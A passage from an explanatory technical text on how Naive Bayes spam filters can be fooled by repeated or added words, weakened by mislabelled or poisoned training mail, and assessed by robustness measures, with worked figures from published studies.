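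Decisive words also cause false positives. If a colleague writes "prize meeting today", the odds of spam are 6 × 1/5 × 1 = 1.2, and the filter blocks a legitimate message. Without "prize", which happened not to occur in the 20 tokens of ham, the odds would be 0.2 and the message would get through.

The effect of deleting a word depends on the filter. In the presence-or-absence version of the example, the absence of "prize" counts as evidence for ham, so deleting the word divides the odds by 10 instead of 6. Graham's filter used only the fifteen most extreme tokens, so if one of them was deleted, the next most extreme token took its place.

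### Lopsided counts and weak smoothing

A word gets a large weight when it is much more common in one class than in the other. Suppose both classes contain the same number of tokens, and a word has occurred 99 times in spam and never in ham. With a smoothing constant of 1, its spam-to-ham ratio is (99 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 100. One copy multiplies the odds of spam by 100, which outweighs two copies of "meeting" that together divide the odds by 25.

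This weight may be justified if the 99 occurrences come from many different messages, but they could also come from one long advertisement that repeats its product's name. A multinomial filter stores only the total, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

The smoothing constant can also decide which of two words has more weight. The ratios below again assume equal class totals.

| Constant a | Word seen once in spam, never in ham | Word seen ten times in spam, once in ham |
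|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 9.9 |

With a = 1, the word with more evidence has the larger ratio. With a = 0.1, the word the filter has seen once outweighs the word it has seen eleven times. With a = 0.01, a single occurrence has slightly more weight than 99 occurrences had with a = 1. A rare name or misspelling from one spam message can then decide the verdict on the next message that contains it.

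### One word repeated a thousand times

A word with a small weight can also decide the verdict if a message contains enough copies of it. The multinomial model counts each copy in full because it treats copies of the same word as independent, just as it does different words. Within a class, it gives a second "meeting" the same probability whether or not the message already contains one.

Words tend to recur in bursts. Suppose "meeting" makes up one in every 1,000 tokens of ham. Under the urn model, a ham message of 200 tokens has an 18% chance of containing the word, and a message that contains it has only about a 10% chance of containing it again. In practice, a message about a meeting is quite likely to repeat the word, while most other messages never use it. Each further copy therefore adds much less evidence than the first. If the word always came in groups of five, the filter would count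 the same evidence five times.

A spammer can exploit this by repeating a word. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) did so with POPFile, a Naive Bayes filter that used every token in a message except common words on an ignore list. It also counted every copy of a word, on the theory that a repeated word matters more.

In a test, POPFile rated a real spam message, a short advertisement for cheap drugs, 0.999829 likely to be spam. The word "one", picked at random from the 1,000 most common English words, was then added to the message 1,000 times. POPFile treated the word as close to neutral, with a probability of 0.536 for ham and 0.464 for spam. With the extra words, POPFile classified the message as ham and put the probability of spam at about 6 × 10^−59.

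The published figures are enough to check this result. The weight of "one" is ln(0.464 / 0.536), or −0.143, so each copy moves the score by 0.143 towards ham. The original odds for spam were about 5,835 to 1, a log-odds score of 8.67. At 0.143 per copy, 61 copies would have been enough to bring the score below zero, where ham is more likely than spam.

| Copies of "one" | Score | Probability of spam |
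|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.67 | 0.9998 |
| 1 | 8.53 | 0.9998 |
| 30 | 4.39 | 0.988 |
| 60 | 0.11 | 0.527 |
| 61 | −0.04 | 0.491 |
| 100 | −5.60 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | −134.08 | 6 × 10^−59 |

The calculation for 1,000 copies matches POPFile's figure, which confirms that the filter added the same small weight for each copy. With spaces, 61 copies of "one" take up 244 characters. To have the same effect as those 61 copies, a word that appears once would have to be more than 5,835 times as likely in ham as in spam.

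This is evasion, since the filter's counts stay the same. The spammer needs a word that points to ham in the recipient's filter, and those words vary between users. Guillion and Graham-Cumming examined the training data of several long-time POPFile users and found that between 50% and 80% of the most common English words pointed to ham, although many did so only slightly. They concluded that a spammer who repeated one of these common words would succeed between 50% and 80% of the time. POPFile's users reported that it normally missed less than 1% of spam.

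Their estimate is based on whether each word's weight points to ham or spam, and the only evasion they showed in full was the drug advertisement. The estimate also assumes that the spammer adds enough copies of the word. If POPFile had given "one" a ham probability of 0.51, the same message would have needed 217 copies, and at 0.501 about 2,200. Adding a word that pointed to spam would have made the message easier to catch.

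### Limiting what one word can contribute

The simplest remedy is to count each word once per message. SpamBayes and DSPAM, another statistical filter, already did this, according to Guillion and Graham-Cumming. If POPFile had done the same, "one" would have lowered the odds for the drug advertisement from 5,835 to about 5,059, no matter how many times the word appeared in the message.

A less drastic option is to cap how many copies of a word count. With a cap of five, "one" could lower the score by only 0.71. Even a word with a ratio of 1/5, such as "meeting" in the small filter, could divide the odds by at most 3,125, too little to get this message through. A weaker spam message might still pass. Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggested basing the cap on the word's share of the message, so that the filter would exclude a word that fills most of the text.

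They also suggested ignoring words with probabilities close to 0.5. SpamBayes ignores those between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that includes "one". On its own, this rule would leave POPFile vulnerable to words just outside the range. A word with a spam probability of 0.39 has a weight of −0.45, so 20 copies would have been enough to change the verdict on the drug advertisement. The spammer would have to guess a word more strongly associated with ham, but would need fewer copies of it.

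They also proposed a longer list of common words to ignore. This would block the words on the list, but a spammer could look for others. Shrinking the score according to message length, as Kołcz and Yih proposed for double counting, would not help at a threshold of even odds, because the score is negative after 1,000 copies of "one" and dividing it by any positive number leaves it negative.

A filter that ignores repetition may lose useful information, such as an advertisement's ten mentions of a prize. In 2007, Alexander Seewald compared SpamBayes, which ignores repetition, with two more elaborate relatives of Naive Bayes, SA-Train and CRM114, on about 65,000 messages from seven users. SpamBayes performed much like the other two and was the most stable. This is indirect evidence that a filter can be competitive without counting repeated words, but the programs also differed in other ways,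 so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that choice.

POPFile and SpamBayes both descend from Naive Bayes, but repeating a word affects them very differently. Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras (2006) observed in *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* that writers on spam do not always acknowledge that the method has several forms. They compared five forms on six collections that combined individual Enron employees' legitimate mail with recent spam. The messages stayed in order of arrival, the proportion of spam varied over time, and the filters learned step by step, as a personal filter would. They compared the filters across the whole trade-off between catching spam and delivering legitimate mail, rather than at a single threshold.

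### One added word on Spambase

Counting each word once prevents the POPFile attack, but a spammer can still add one copy of a well-chosen word. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, tested this on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 messages, 1,813 of them spam. They recorded only which of 54 words each message contained, so repetition had no effect. They trained a Naive Bayes filter on three quarters of the messages and tested it on the rest, repeating the experiment with 100 random splits of the data.

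The simulated spammer could add at most one of the 54 words to each spam message and left the ham unchanged. He knew the spam probability the filter would assign to every altered version, so he could choose the best word each time. Few real spammers know this much, so the test measures what one word can do in the worst case.

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the attack reduced accuracy from 0.886 to 0.761 and raised the share of spam that the filter missed from 19% to 50%. Adding one word therefore got about 38% of the previously caught spam past the filter. In each of those messages the added word was decisive, since deleting it would restore the original verdict.

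Their table also gives a false positive rate of 0.680 both before and after the attack. The rate should stay the same, because nobody altered the ham, but 0.680 is inconsistent with the other figures. Out of 1,000 messages in Spambase's proportions, 394 would be spam and 606 ham. Without the attack, the filter would miss 19% of the spam, or 75 messages. If it also blocked 68% of the ham, or 412 messages, its accuracy would be only 0.513. With a false positive rate of 0.068, it would block 41 ham messages and its accuracy would be 0.884, close to the reported 0.886. The same rate gives an accuracy of 0.762 after the attack, against a reported 0.761.

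0.680 also appears in one table of the 2018 paper. Another table there gives a false positive rate of 0.066 for an attack on Spambase with up to two added words, so 0.680 is almost certainly a misprint of 0.068, with the decimal point misplaced.

The damage varied widely between the 100 divisions of the data, and accuracy after the attack had a standard deviation of 0.101. Results on the same collection were more stable in a later work, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021). Across ten repetitions, accuracy fell from 0.891 to 0.774, with a standard deviation of 0.026 after the attack. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) also cites work in which adding one word significantly reduced a Naive Bayes filter's accuracy.

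When an attacker could add up to two words to each spam message, Naveiro and colleagues' filter missed 60% of the spam in Spambase and all of it in two other collections, Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. The Enron-Spam filter was poor even without the attack, blocking 28% of unaltered legitimate email. The Ling-Spam filter blocked only 4%, so its failure under attack is harder to attribute to poor overall performance.

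A cautious threshold makes the problem worse. Naveiro and colleagues also tested filters that penalized blocking ham more than missing spam. Their most cautious setting scored a correct verdict as 1, a missed spam message as −1 and a blocked ham message as −10, so the filter should block a message only if the odds for spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. Raising the threshold from 1 to 5.5 reduces every spam message's margin by 1.70, so a weaker ham word is enough to get it through. The filter's results under attack became clearly worse as the penalty for blocking ham increased.

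Naveiro and colleagues then kept the Naive Bayes probabilities but changed the decision rule to account for the possibility that a spammer added one of the words in the message. For each possible addition, they estimate how likely it is and include the probability of the original spam message, without that word, in the total for spam.

Suppose "meeting" occurs in 1/6 of ordinary spam and 5/6 of ham, and the rest of a message gives odds of 2.5 to 1 that it is spam. The usual rule multiplies 2.5 by 1/5 to get 0.5, so the message passes. If spammers add "meeting" to every spam message that lacks it, the word's ratio becomes 1 / (5/6) = 1.2, and the odds rise to 3. If they add it to only half of those messages, the word occurs in 7/12 of spam, its ratio is 0.7, and the odds are 1.75. With either of these ratios, the filter blocks the message.

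On Spambase, the new rule had an accuracy of 0.919 under the one-word attack and missed 17.7% of the spam. It helped that the filter's assumptions about the spammer were accurate on average, but accuracy stayed above 0.87 when the researchers made the spammer's beliefs differ from those assumptions. These results suggest that much of the damage came from treating altered spam as ordinary spam, since the new rule kept the same word probabilities.

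### How far the probabilities can shift before the verdict changes

Deleting a word tests whether a verdict depends on that word. Another test is to change the filter's probabilities slightly and see whether the verdict stays the same. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, proposed a way to calculate the smallest change that could alter a single prediction. When this robustness value is low, small errors in the estimated probabilities could change the verdict.

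The method mixes each word's learned probability p with an arbitrary probability p*, giving (1 − ε) × p + ε × p*, where ε is the share of the mixture that comes from p*. The robustness value is the smallest ε at which some choice of the arbitrary probabilities makes another verdict at least as probable as the original.

For Naive Bayes, they apply this mixture separately to the prior and to each word's probabilities. If the verdict is spam, the worst case reduces every factor in the spam product to (1 − ε) × p and raises every factor in the ham product to (1 − ε) × p + ε. The verdict reaches its limit when the two products are equal. With t = ε / (1 − ε), this happens when

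(P(ham) + t) × (P(word 1 | ham) + t) × … × (P(word n | ham) + t) = P(spam) × P(word 1 | spam) × … × P(word n | spam)

The left side increases with t, so a program can find the solution by trying values and narrowing the range. The calculation works for the small filter if each token in the message counts as a separate feature that could have been any of the ten words.

| Message | Odds for spam | Verdict at even odds | Robustness value |
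|---|---|---|---|
| free prize today | 15 | spam | 7.7% |
| free prize today meeting | 3 | spam | 2.1% |
| free prize today meeting meeting | 0.6 | ham | 0.7% |

The first occurrence of "meeting" leaves the verdict unchanged but makes it much less robust. After the second, the filter classifies the message as ham, but mixing less than 1% of an arbitrary distribution into its probability model could reverse that verdict.

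Detavernier and De Bock also define a global value, which mixes arbitrary probabilities into the distribution of whole messages. This value is d / (1 + d), where d is the difference between the two products, including the priors. For "free prize today" it is only 0.2%. Any exact combination of words in a long message is so improbable that d is close to zero even when the evidence is strong. The separate calculation for each word is therefore easier to interpret for e-mail.

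The choice of mixture affects the result. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) extended the method to other measures of shift. One of them, total variation distance, lets each probability rise or fall by up to a fixed amount. By this measure, the verdict on "free prize today" stays the same under shifts of up to about 4.3 percentage points. Another, based on the chi-squared divergence, allows a smaller absolute shift for a probability near zero than for one near a half.

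The researchers tested whether robustness values identify unreliable predictions by discarding the least robust predictions first. Across 11 data sets, the average accuracy of Naive Bayes was about 82% after they discarded the least robust tenth of its predictions. When they kept only the most robust tenth, it was between 91.7% and 93.1%, depending on the robustness measure. Ordinary measures of uncertainty did about as well, at 91.4% to 92.5%, and the researchers declined to name a best method. In the 2025 experiments, which used artificial data, robustness values worked better than uncertainty measures when training data were scarce or differed from the test data.

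These values measure only resistance to errors in the filter's probabilities. Detavernier and De Bock treat resistance to a spammer who changes the words as a separate problem. "Free prize today" has the highest robustness value in the table, but adding one word with a ratio below 1/15 would get it past the filter at even odds.

A small change in a word's estimated probability can overturn a verdict that looks certain. With 1,000 copies of "one" added, POPFile calculated odds of more than 10^58 to 1 that the message was ham. If it had estimated the word's ham probability at 0.502 instead of 0.536, the copies would have lowered the score by only about 8, and POPFile would still have classified the message as spam.

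## Training on wrongly labelled mail

A filter's word probabilities also shift when some of its training mail has the wrong label. A spam message labelled as ham adds its tokens to the ham counts, where they count the same as tokens from real ham. The damage from this label noise depends on how many messages are mislabelled and which ones.

### Where wrong labels come from

In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) cite error rates of 3% to 7% for people asked to sort messages into spam and ham. They suspect that labels from a "report spam" button may be worse, because the system assumes that every unreported message is ham. A user who deletes spam without reporting it therefore trains the filter to accept it.

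The TREC 2005 Public Spam Corpus, 92,189 messages assembled for an annual evaluation of spam filters, has both careful labels and labels from ordinary people. Visitors to a website called SpamOrHam judged these messages. The site showed each visitor random messages, both as Microsoft Outlook would display them and in raw form, with buttons for "spam", "ham" and "not sure" (Virus Bulletin, 2006).

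Cormack and Kołcz compared the visitors' votes with the official labels on 80,476 messages and found disagreement on 6.9%. By their counts, visitors labelled 10.5% of the official ham as spam, but only 4.2% of the official spam as ham. Two visitors judging the same message disagreed 10% of the time.

Paid workers can do worse. In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack (2009) paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one cent for each message they labelled. The workers mislabelled 5% of one collection and 16% of another. Sculley and Cormack required a better track record from the workers on the first collection, but the second may also have been harder to judge.

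People can disagree about whether a message is spam without either label being a mistake. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) uses the term "gray mail" for messages that could reasonably be considered either spam or good. If 60% of a shop newsletter's recipients call it spam and 40% call it ham, a filter that gives every copy the same label is wrong for at least 40% of them. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) reports, based on a large collection of real mail, that even an optimal filter does badly on gray mail unless it considers each user's preferences. A shared filter caught up to 40% more spam when a small model of each user was added.

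A filter can also create wrong labels itself if it trains on its own verdicts to save users the work of labelling mail. The small filter trained on eight messages wrongly blocked a colleague's "prize meeting today" at odds of 1.2. If it adds that message to its spam counts, the word ratios for the same message multiply to 2.6, so the filter rates it as even more likely to be spam. If the message goes into the ham counts instead, the ratios multiply to 0.53, and the next copy gets through.

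### How random flips weaken a word

The simplest kind of label noise flips each label with the same probability q, regardless of the message's class or content. Assume that the training mail has equal numbers of spam and ham messages, with equal numbers of tokens in each class. After the flips, a share q of the messages labelled spam are really ham, and the same share of those labelled ham are really spam. The filter's likelihoods become

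P(word | labelled spam) = (1 − q) × P(word | spam) + q × P(word | ham)

P(word | labelled ham) = q × P(word | spam) + (1 − q) × P(word | ham)

Dividing the first by the second, and writing r for the word's original ratio P(word | spam) / P(word | ham), gives the new ratio:

r′ = ((1 − q) × r + q) / (q × r + 1 − q)

If q is below 0.5, r′ is above 1 whenever r is above 1, and below 1 whenever r is below 1. Each word is therefore still evidence for the same class, but weaker evidence. Even a word that never occurs in real ham will occur in the misfiled spam, so r′ cannot exceed (1 − q) / q. For words that are evidence for ham, r′ cannot fall below q / (1 − q).

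| Share of labels flipped | Highest possible ratio | Ratio of 100 becomes | Ratio of 6 becomes | Ratio of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 100 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 50 | 5.7 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 19 | 16 | 4.6 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 9 | 8.3 | 3.7 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 0.88 |

Wrong labels reduce the weights of the strongest words the most. With 10% of labels flipped, a ratio of 100 falls to 8.3, which cuts the word's weight by more than half, from 4.61 to 2.11. A ratio of 0.5 moves only to 0.58, and its weight shrinks by about a fifth.

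These figures are for a filter with plenty of training mail. The effect of wrong labels on rare words also depends on chance. If a word has occurred in only one training message, a 10% flip rate gives it a 10% chance of indicating the wrong class.

### A verdict that random noise reverses

Noise in the labels weakens strong words more than weak ones, so it can change how the filter classifies a message when the two conflict. Suppose a message has one word with a ratio of 100 and six words with a ratio of 0.5 each, and that words really are independent within each class. If the prior odds are even, the odds for spam are 100 / 2⁶ = 1.56, and the filter correctly classifies the message as spam.

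If 10% of the labels are flipped at random before training, the ratios become 8.27 and 0.579. Multiplying the ratios for all the words in the message gives odds of 0.31, so the filter now classifies it as ham, although each word is still evidence for the same class as before.

Even with the noisy labels, such a message is still more likely than not to be labelled "spam". The exact odds are 1.43, found by applying the formula for r′ to the whole message, with r = 1.56, instead of to each word. The table shows how the filter's odds move away from this figure as the six weaker words are added one at a time.

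| Weak ham words | True odds for spam | Exact odds of the label "spam" | Retrained filter's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| 1 | 50 | 7.64 | 4.79 |
| 2 | 25 | 6.65 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 5.28 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 0.31 |

The filter changes its verdict at the fourth weak word, when the true odds for spam are still above 6.

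The cause is the independence assumption. Words were independent within each of the original classes, but each noisy class is a mixture of spam and ham, which makes its words associated. Of the messages labelled ham that contain the strong spam word, 92% are misfiled spam. Misfiled spam contains the weak ham words only half as often as real ham does, so these words are rarer in this group than in the rest of the mail labelled ham. Once the strong word is present, the first weak ham word should therefore lower the odds of the label "spam" only slightly, multiplying them by 0.92. The filter multiplies them by 0.58, the figure for the mail as a whole.

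More training mail would not help, because the formula does not depend on the number of messages. The error can also cause the filter to block legitimate mail. Suppose a colleague's message contains one word that is 100 times as common in ham and six words that are each twice as common in spam. The true odds of spam are 0.64, but the retrained filter calculates 3.2 and blocks the message.

SpamBayes' score changes less in this example. If each word has occurred often enough for its raw score to dominate, the original message scores 0.53 before the flips and 0.41 after. The program would label it "unsure" both times.

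### Why immunity to random noise does not protect Naive Bayes

General theorems about learning seem to promise that random flips do no lasting harm. Suppose a classifier makes errors on a share e of correctly labelled messages. If a share q of labels are flipped at random, it disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

e × (1 − q) + (1 − e) × q = q + (1 − 2q) × e

With q = 0.1, a filter with a true error rate of 2% disagrees with 11.6% of the noisy labels, and one with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 14%, so the better filter still scores better. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes this as preserving the expected ordering of hypotheses. A learner that picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements can therefore ignore the noise, although it needs more examples as the noise rate rises.

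Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues call this property immunity in *Label Noise* (2024). They also derive an upper limit on the extra errors from ignoring the noise, including noise that depends on the message. The limit requires, among other conditions, that the classifiers the learner can choose from include the best possible one for the noisy labels.

The seven-word example meets that condition because the original filter adds up fixed weights, its verdicts are the best possible on clean mail, and randomly flipping labels does not change which verdicts are best. With enough mail, a learner that searched all such sets of weights for the one that disagreed with the fewest labels would reach verdicts as good as the original filter's. Naive Bayes does not search this way, so the theorem does not apply to it, even though a good set of weights exists.

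Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may be impractical. Diochnos gives an example of a simple class of rules for which this search is computationally hard. Logistic regression and similar methods choose weights using a smoother measure than the number of errors, so this immunity does not automatically cover them either.

Immunity to wrong labels also requires both kinds of error to be equally harmful. If a fraction q of labels is flipped and P is the true probability that a message is spam, the message is labelled "spam" with probability q + (1 − 2q) × P. With 10% of labels flipped, this never exceeds 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A filter that learned these noisy probabilities perfectly would therefore never block a message at the strict threshold of 999 to 1, however obvious the spam. *An Empirical Study of the Noise Impact on Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Zhu, 2007) likewise found that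 mislabelled examples become a serious concern when one kind of error is very harmful.

The independence assumption can partly offset random labelling noise. If a message contains two independent words with ratios of 100, the true odds that it is spam are 10,000, but the exact odds that it is labelled spam are just under 9. Naive Bayes multiplies the two ratios learned from the noisy labels, 8.27 each, and gets 68, which is closer to the true odds. The filter can therefore tolerate a good deal of random noise when the evidence in a message all points the same way, but it is more likely to misclassify messages with mixed evidence.

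### Errors that depend on the class or the message

Real labelling errors rarely affect both classes equally. Suppose a mailbox has equal amounts of spam and ham, and its owner never reports ham as spam but leaves 30% of the spam unreported. The mail labelled spam is then all spam, but 23% of the mail labelled ham is spam too. A word that is 100 times as frequent in spam as in ham will appear to be only 4.2 times as frequent, while the ratio for a ham word barely changes, from 1/100 to 1/77. The filter will let more spam through because only its spam words have lost most of their weight.

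In this case, even a learner that fitted the noisy labels perfectly would make mistakes. The probability that a message carries the label "spam" is only 0.7 × P, which exceeds one half only if the true odds for spam are above 2.5. The learner would accept any message with lower odds. If the error rates for the two classes are known, a program can correct for them. Zhu and colleagues note that several methods rely on these rates, which can be estimated from the data under certain assumptions.

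Gray mail and a filter's own mistakes are harder to correct because these errors depend on what a message contains. To measure the damage, Zhu and colleagues compare the noisy probability with the true one for each message. With two classes, their "relative signal strength" is

(noisy probability of spam − 1/2) / (true probability of spam − 1/2)

or zero if this is negative. For random flips at 10%, it is 0.8 for every message. It falls to zero where most labels for a kind of message are wrong, and there no learner can recover the truth from the labels alone. If such messages make up a share ε of the mail, then in the worst case even the best learner makes extra errors on at least ε/2 of all messages, however much mail it trains on.

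### Filters trained on people's labels

In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008), Sculley and Cormack showed that noisy labels could harm or even break leading filters, including recent winners of the TREC evaluation. They modified the filters to make them more robust to uniform random errors, but the changes worked less well against errors by real users.

Cormack and Kołcz questioned whether real labelling errors are worse than random ones. They argued that mistakes in the labels used for testing had distorted the earlier results. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, for example, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% may appear to have an error rate between 5.5% and 6.5%.

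Cormack and Kołcz trained 17 filters on the SpamOrHam votes. Each filter classified the messages in order and learned from the visitor's label after each verdict. They then measured errors against the official TREC labels and against a second set of labels, made by combining all the filters' verdicts. The second set agreed better with independent judgements, though they acknowledged that it might also reflect mistakes the filters had in common. The table gives each filter's error rate at the threshold where it misclassifies equal shares of spam and ham.

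| Filter trained on visitors' labels | Error by TREC labels | Error by combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 5.99% | 5.37% |
| Naive Bayes on four-character strings | 4.62% | 3.60% |
| Logistic regression | 4.27% | 3.61% |
| Naive Bayes on words | 4.14% | 3.36% |
| Bogofilter | 2.88% | 2.01% |
| Logistic regression, slower learning | 2.13% | 1.26% |
| Support vector machine, less strict fit | 1.82% | 0.85% |

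A support vector machine sets all its weights together to separate the two classes as widely as possible. Its original setting strongly favoured fitting every label, including the wrong ones, and it did worst of all. It did best when Cormack and Kołcz allowed more training messages to fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Lowering the learning rate of logistic regression, so that each message changed the weights less, also removed much of its error.

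Naive Bayes was more accurate than the strict support vector machine and about as accurate as ordinary logistic regression. It has some natural protection against wrong labels, because each one adds only one message to the wrong counts and cannot make the filter readjust all its weights. The researchers also tried a common remedy for noise on several filters, training eight copies of each on random eighths of the mail and combining the results. By the combined labels, this reduced the error of logistic regression from 3.61% to 1.30% but raised that of Naive Bayes on words from 3.36% to 3.87%. Naive Bayes already averages over all its training messages, so it probably gained little from the copies and lost some accuracy because each copy trained on less mail.

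The table does not show how much of each filter's error came from the wrong labels, because Cormack and Kołcz did not report results for the same filters trained on correct labels. They note that with accurate labels, logistic regression had an overall error rate below 0.5% on this corpus. Naive Bayes would probably have done worse than that even with accurate labels. In their 2009 experiments, Sculley and Cormack found it roughly ten times worse than logistic regression, although they did not report its results in detail.

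The order of the filters also changed on a second collection, in which recipients had labelled 198,574 messages, and the method that had suffered most from the SpamOrHam votes was among the best. Cormack and Kołcz measured how often each filter gave a random ham message a higher spam score than a random spam message. By the combined labels, this happened 1.55% of the time with the strict support vector machine, 1.59% with Bogofilter, 2.24% with Naive Bayes on four-character strings and 2.93% with logistic regression.

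Simpler filters can also cope better with wrong labels. Sculley and Cormack built "mini-filters" that used between 2 and 64 four-character strings instead of millions, then trained them on people's labels and tested them against carefully assigned ones. On two of three collections, several mini-filters were more accurate than a support vector machine that used every string. Sculley and Cormack attributed this to a less flexible model having less room to fit individual errors.

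### Flips chosen to do damage

An attacker who can change labels will choose the messages that most affect the filter. Suppose a training set has 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, and "prize" appears in 100 of the spam messages and one of the ham. In a filter that records only whether a word is present, the spam-to-ham ratio for "prize" is 100. Flipping 5% of all labels at random would reduce it to about 16. If an attacker instead relabels 99 of the spam messages that contain "prize", slightly under 5% of the total, the word appears in one of 901 messages labelled spam and 100 of 1,099 labelled ham. The ratio falls to about 1/82, which makes "prize" strong evidence of ham.

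Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, tested an attack that chooses which training labels to flip. The target was a linear classifier, which adds up weights as Naive Bayes does but fits them jointly. The attack tried flipping each label in turn, kept the flip that did the most damage on a separate set of examples, and repeated. With 20% of labels flipped, the average error on Spambase rose by a factor of 4.5. This is a severe test, because the attacker knew the training data and the learning method, and had to flip only 20 labels in a training set of 100 examples.

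Naive Bayes is also vulnerable when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. On the Spambase and TREC 2006c collections, flipping a fifth of the labels to make the filter miss spam raised its false negative rate by about 20%. Its reputation for tolerating noise therefore depends on the errors being scattered. Diochnos treats poisoning separately from noise and gives an example in which an adversary with a fairly modest budget makes even a learner that minimises disagreements with the training labels choose a disastrous classifier.

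An attacker needs access to the training mail, or to the people who sort it, to change its labels. Organised false reports are one way to get this access. Other attacks on the training data use messages that users correctly label as spam.

### Cleaning the labels

A wrongly labelled message often resembles correctly labelled ones, so a program can look for labels that conflict with those of similar messages. Paudice and colleagues compared each training example with its nearest neighbours and gave it their most common label if a large enough share of them agreed. On Spambase, when 20% of labels were flipped, this kept the error close to its level on clean data. Without an attack, it made the classifier slightly worse because it also changed some correct labels. The method needed a small set of trusted examples to choose the number of neighbours.

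This approach suits spam because spammers send many near-identical copies, so one misfiled copy will have correctly labelled neighbours. It suits gray mail less because, if most recipients of a newsletter call it spam, the program will override the labels of the minority who want it.

Cormack and Kołcz describe an older approach that discards training messages a classifier confidently gets wrong. This is risky for a spam filter because a legitimate message full of spam words looks like a labelling error. A filter learns from these rare messages not to block similar legitimate mail, such as a colleague's message about a prize. Discarding them would make the training mail look cleaner but could increase false positives.

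*Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposed another option, a system that tracks how reliably each user reports spam and relies on feedback from trustworthy users. This can limit the influence of careless or malicious reporters, but it does not settle honest disagreements about gray mail.

If the flips are random and their rate is known, one can also try to reverse their effect on each word:

r = ((1 − q) × r′ − q) / (1 − q − q × r′)

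With q = 0.1, this turns a ratio of 8.27 back into 100. Near the ceiling of 9, however, small differences in the counts change the result greatly. A noisy ratio of 8.5 becomes 151, and one of 8.8 becomes 391. A ratio of 9.1, which can easily occur by chance in a finite mailbox, gives a negative number. The correction is therefore least reliable for the strong words that lost the most weight.

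## Spam written to pass the filter

Mislabelled mail changes the weights that a filter learns, but a spammer can also evade the filter without changing them. In a good word attack, the spammer adds words that the filter associates with ham until the message's spam score drops below the threshold.

Because each word has a fixed weight, adding the same words to a pill advertisement and a loan offer lowers both spam scores by the same amount. A spammer who has found a good set of words can therefore paste it into every later message and predict how far the score will fall. If a word's effect depended on the words around it, a list that worked for the pill advertisement might fail for the loan offer.

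Adding a word has a less consistent effect in filters that score only the most extreme tokens, such as Graham's and SpamBayes, because the filter may not count the word.

### Graham's reply

Graham (2002) wrote in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that there are only two ways past a statistical filter, using fewer bad words or using more innocent ones. He expected the second, a good word attack, to fail. He reasoned that the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and family and terms from that person's work, which differ for every recipient and which a spammer cannot discover.

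In his view, random padding would not help either. Neutral words such as "onion" cannot displace "viagra" from the fifteen tokens the filter uses, however many the spammer adds.

The limit of fifteen would help the spammer if the added words really were innocent. Suppose a message contains fifteen words that each have a spam probability of 0.971, like "cash" in Graham's example. Seven added names with a probability of 0.01 each are more extreme, so they take seven of the fifteen places. The eight remaining spam words each multiply the odds for spam by about 33, and the seven names each divide them by 99, which leaves odds of about 60 to 1 that the message is ham.

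Graham's argument therefore depends on the claims that the best ham words differ between recipients and that a spammer needs the best ones. The first is hard to dispute. Guillion and Graham-Cumming's later study of POPFile gives a reason to doubt the second, since at least half of the most common English words counted as evidence of ham in each user's filter.

Graham feared that the few people who answer spam would never bother to train a filter, so he urged AOL and Microsoft to start everyone off with one built from all their users' mail. This proposal weakens his own defence, because such a filter has the same good words for everybody until a user retrains it.

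### Guessing good words without feedback

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would have to add to a message to get it past a filter. Their training data was 500,000 messages that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004. Most volunteers had labelled few messages, so Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all users. It used just under 290,000 features, mostly words from the subject line and body, along with properties of the headers. They tested it on 10,000 messages that other people received in the first eight days of May.

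Lowd and Meek compared Naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which is logistic regression on words and fits all its weights together. They set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10% of the ham, a high rate that they attributed partly to wrong or disputed labels. At this setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than Naive Bayes.

Both filters were easier to fool in a brief test at a false positive rate of 5%. As in the Spambase experiments, spam exceeded the more cautious threshold by a smaller margin. A filter in daily use has to block far less than 5% of ham, so a spammer would probably need fewer words to fool it than the figures below suggest.

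To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then moves that message a hundredth of the way to the threshold, and adding any list of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam past the filter.

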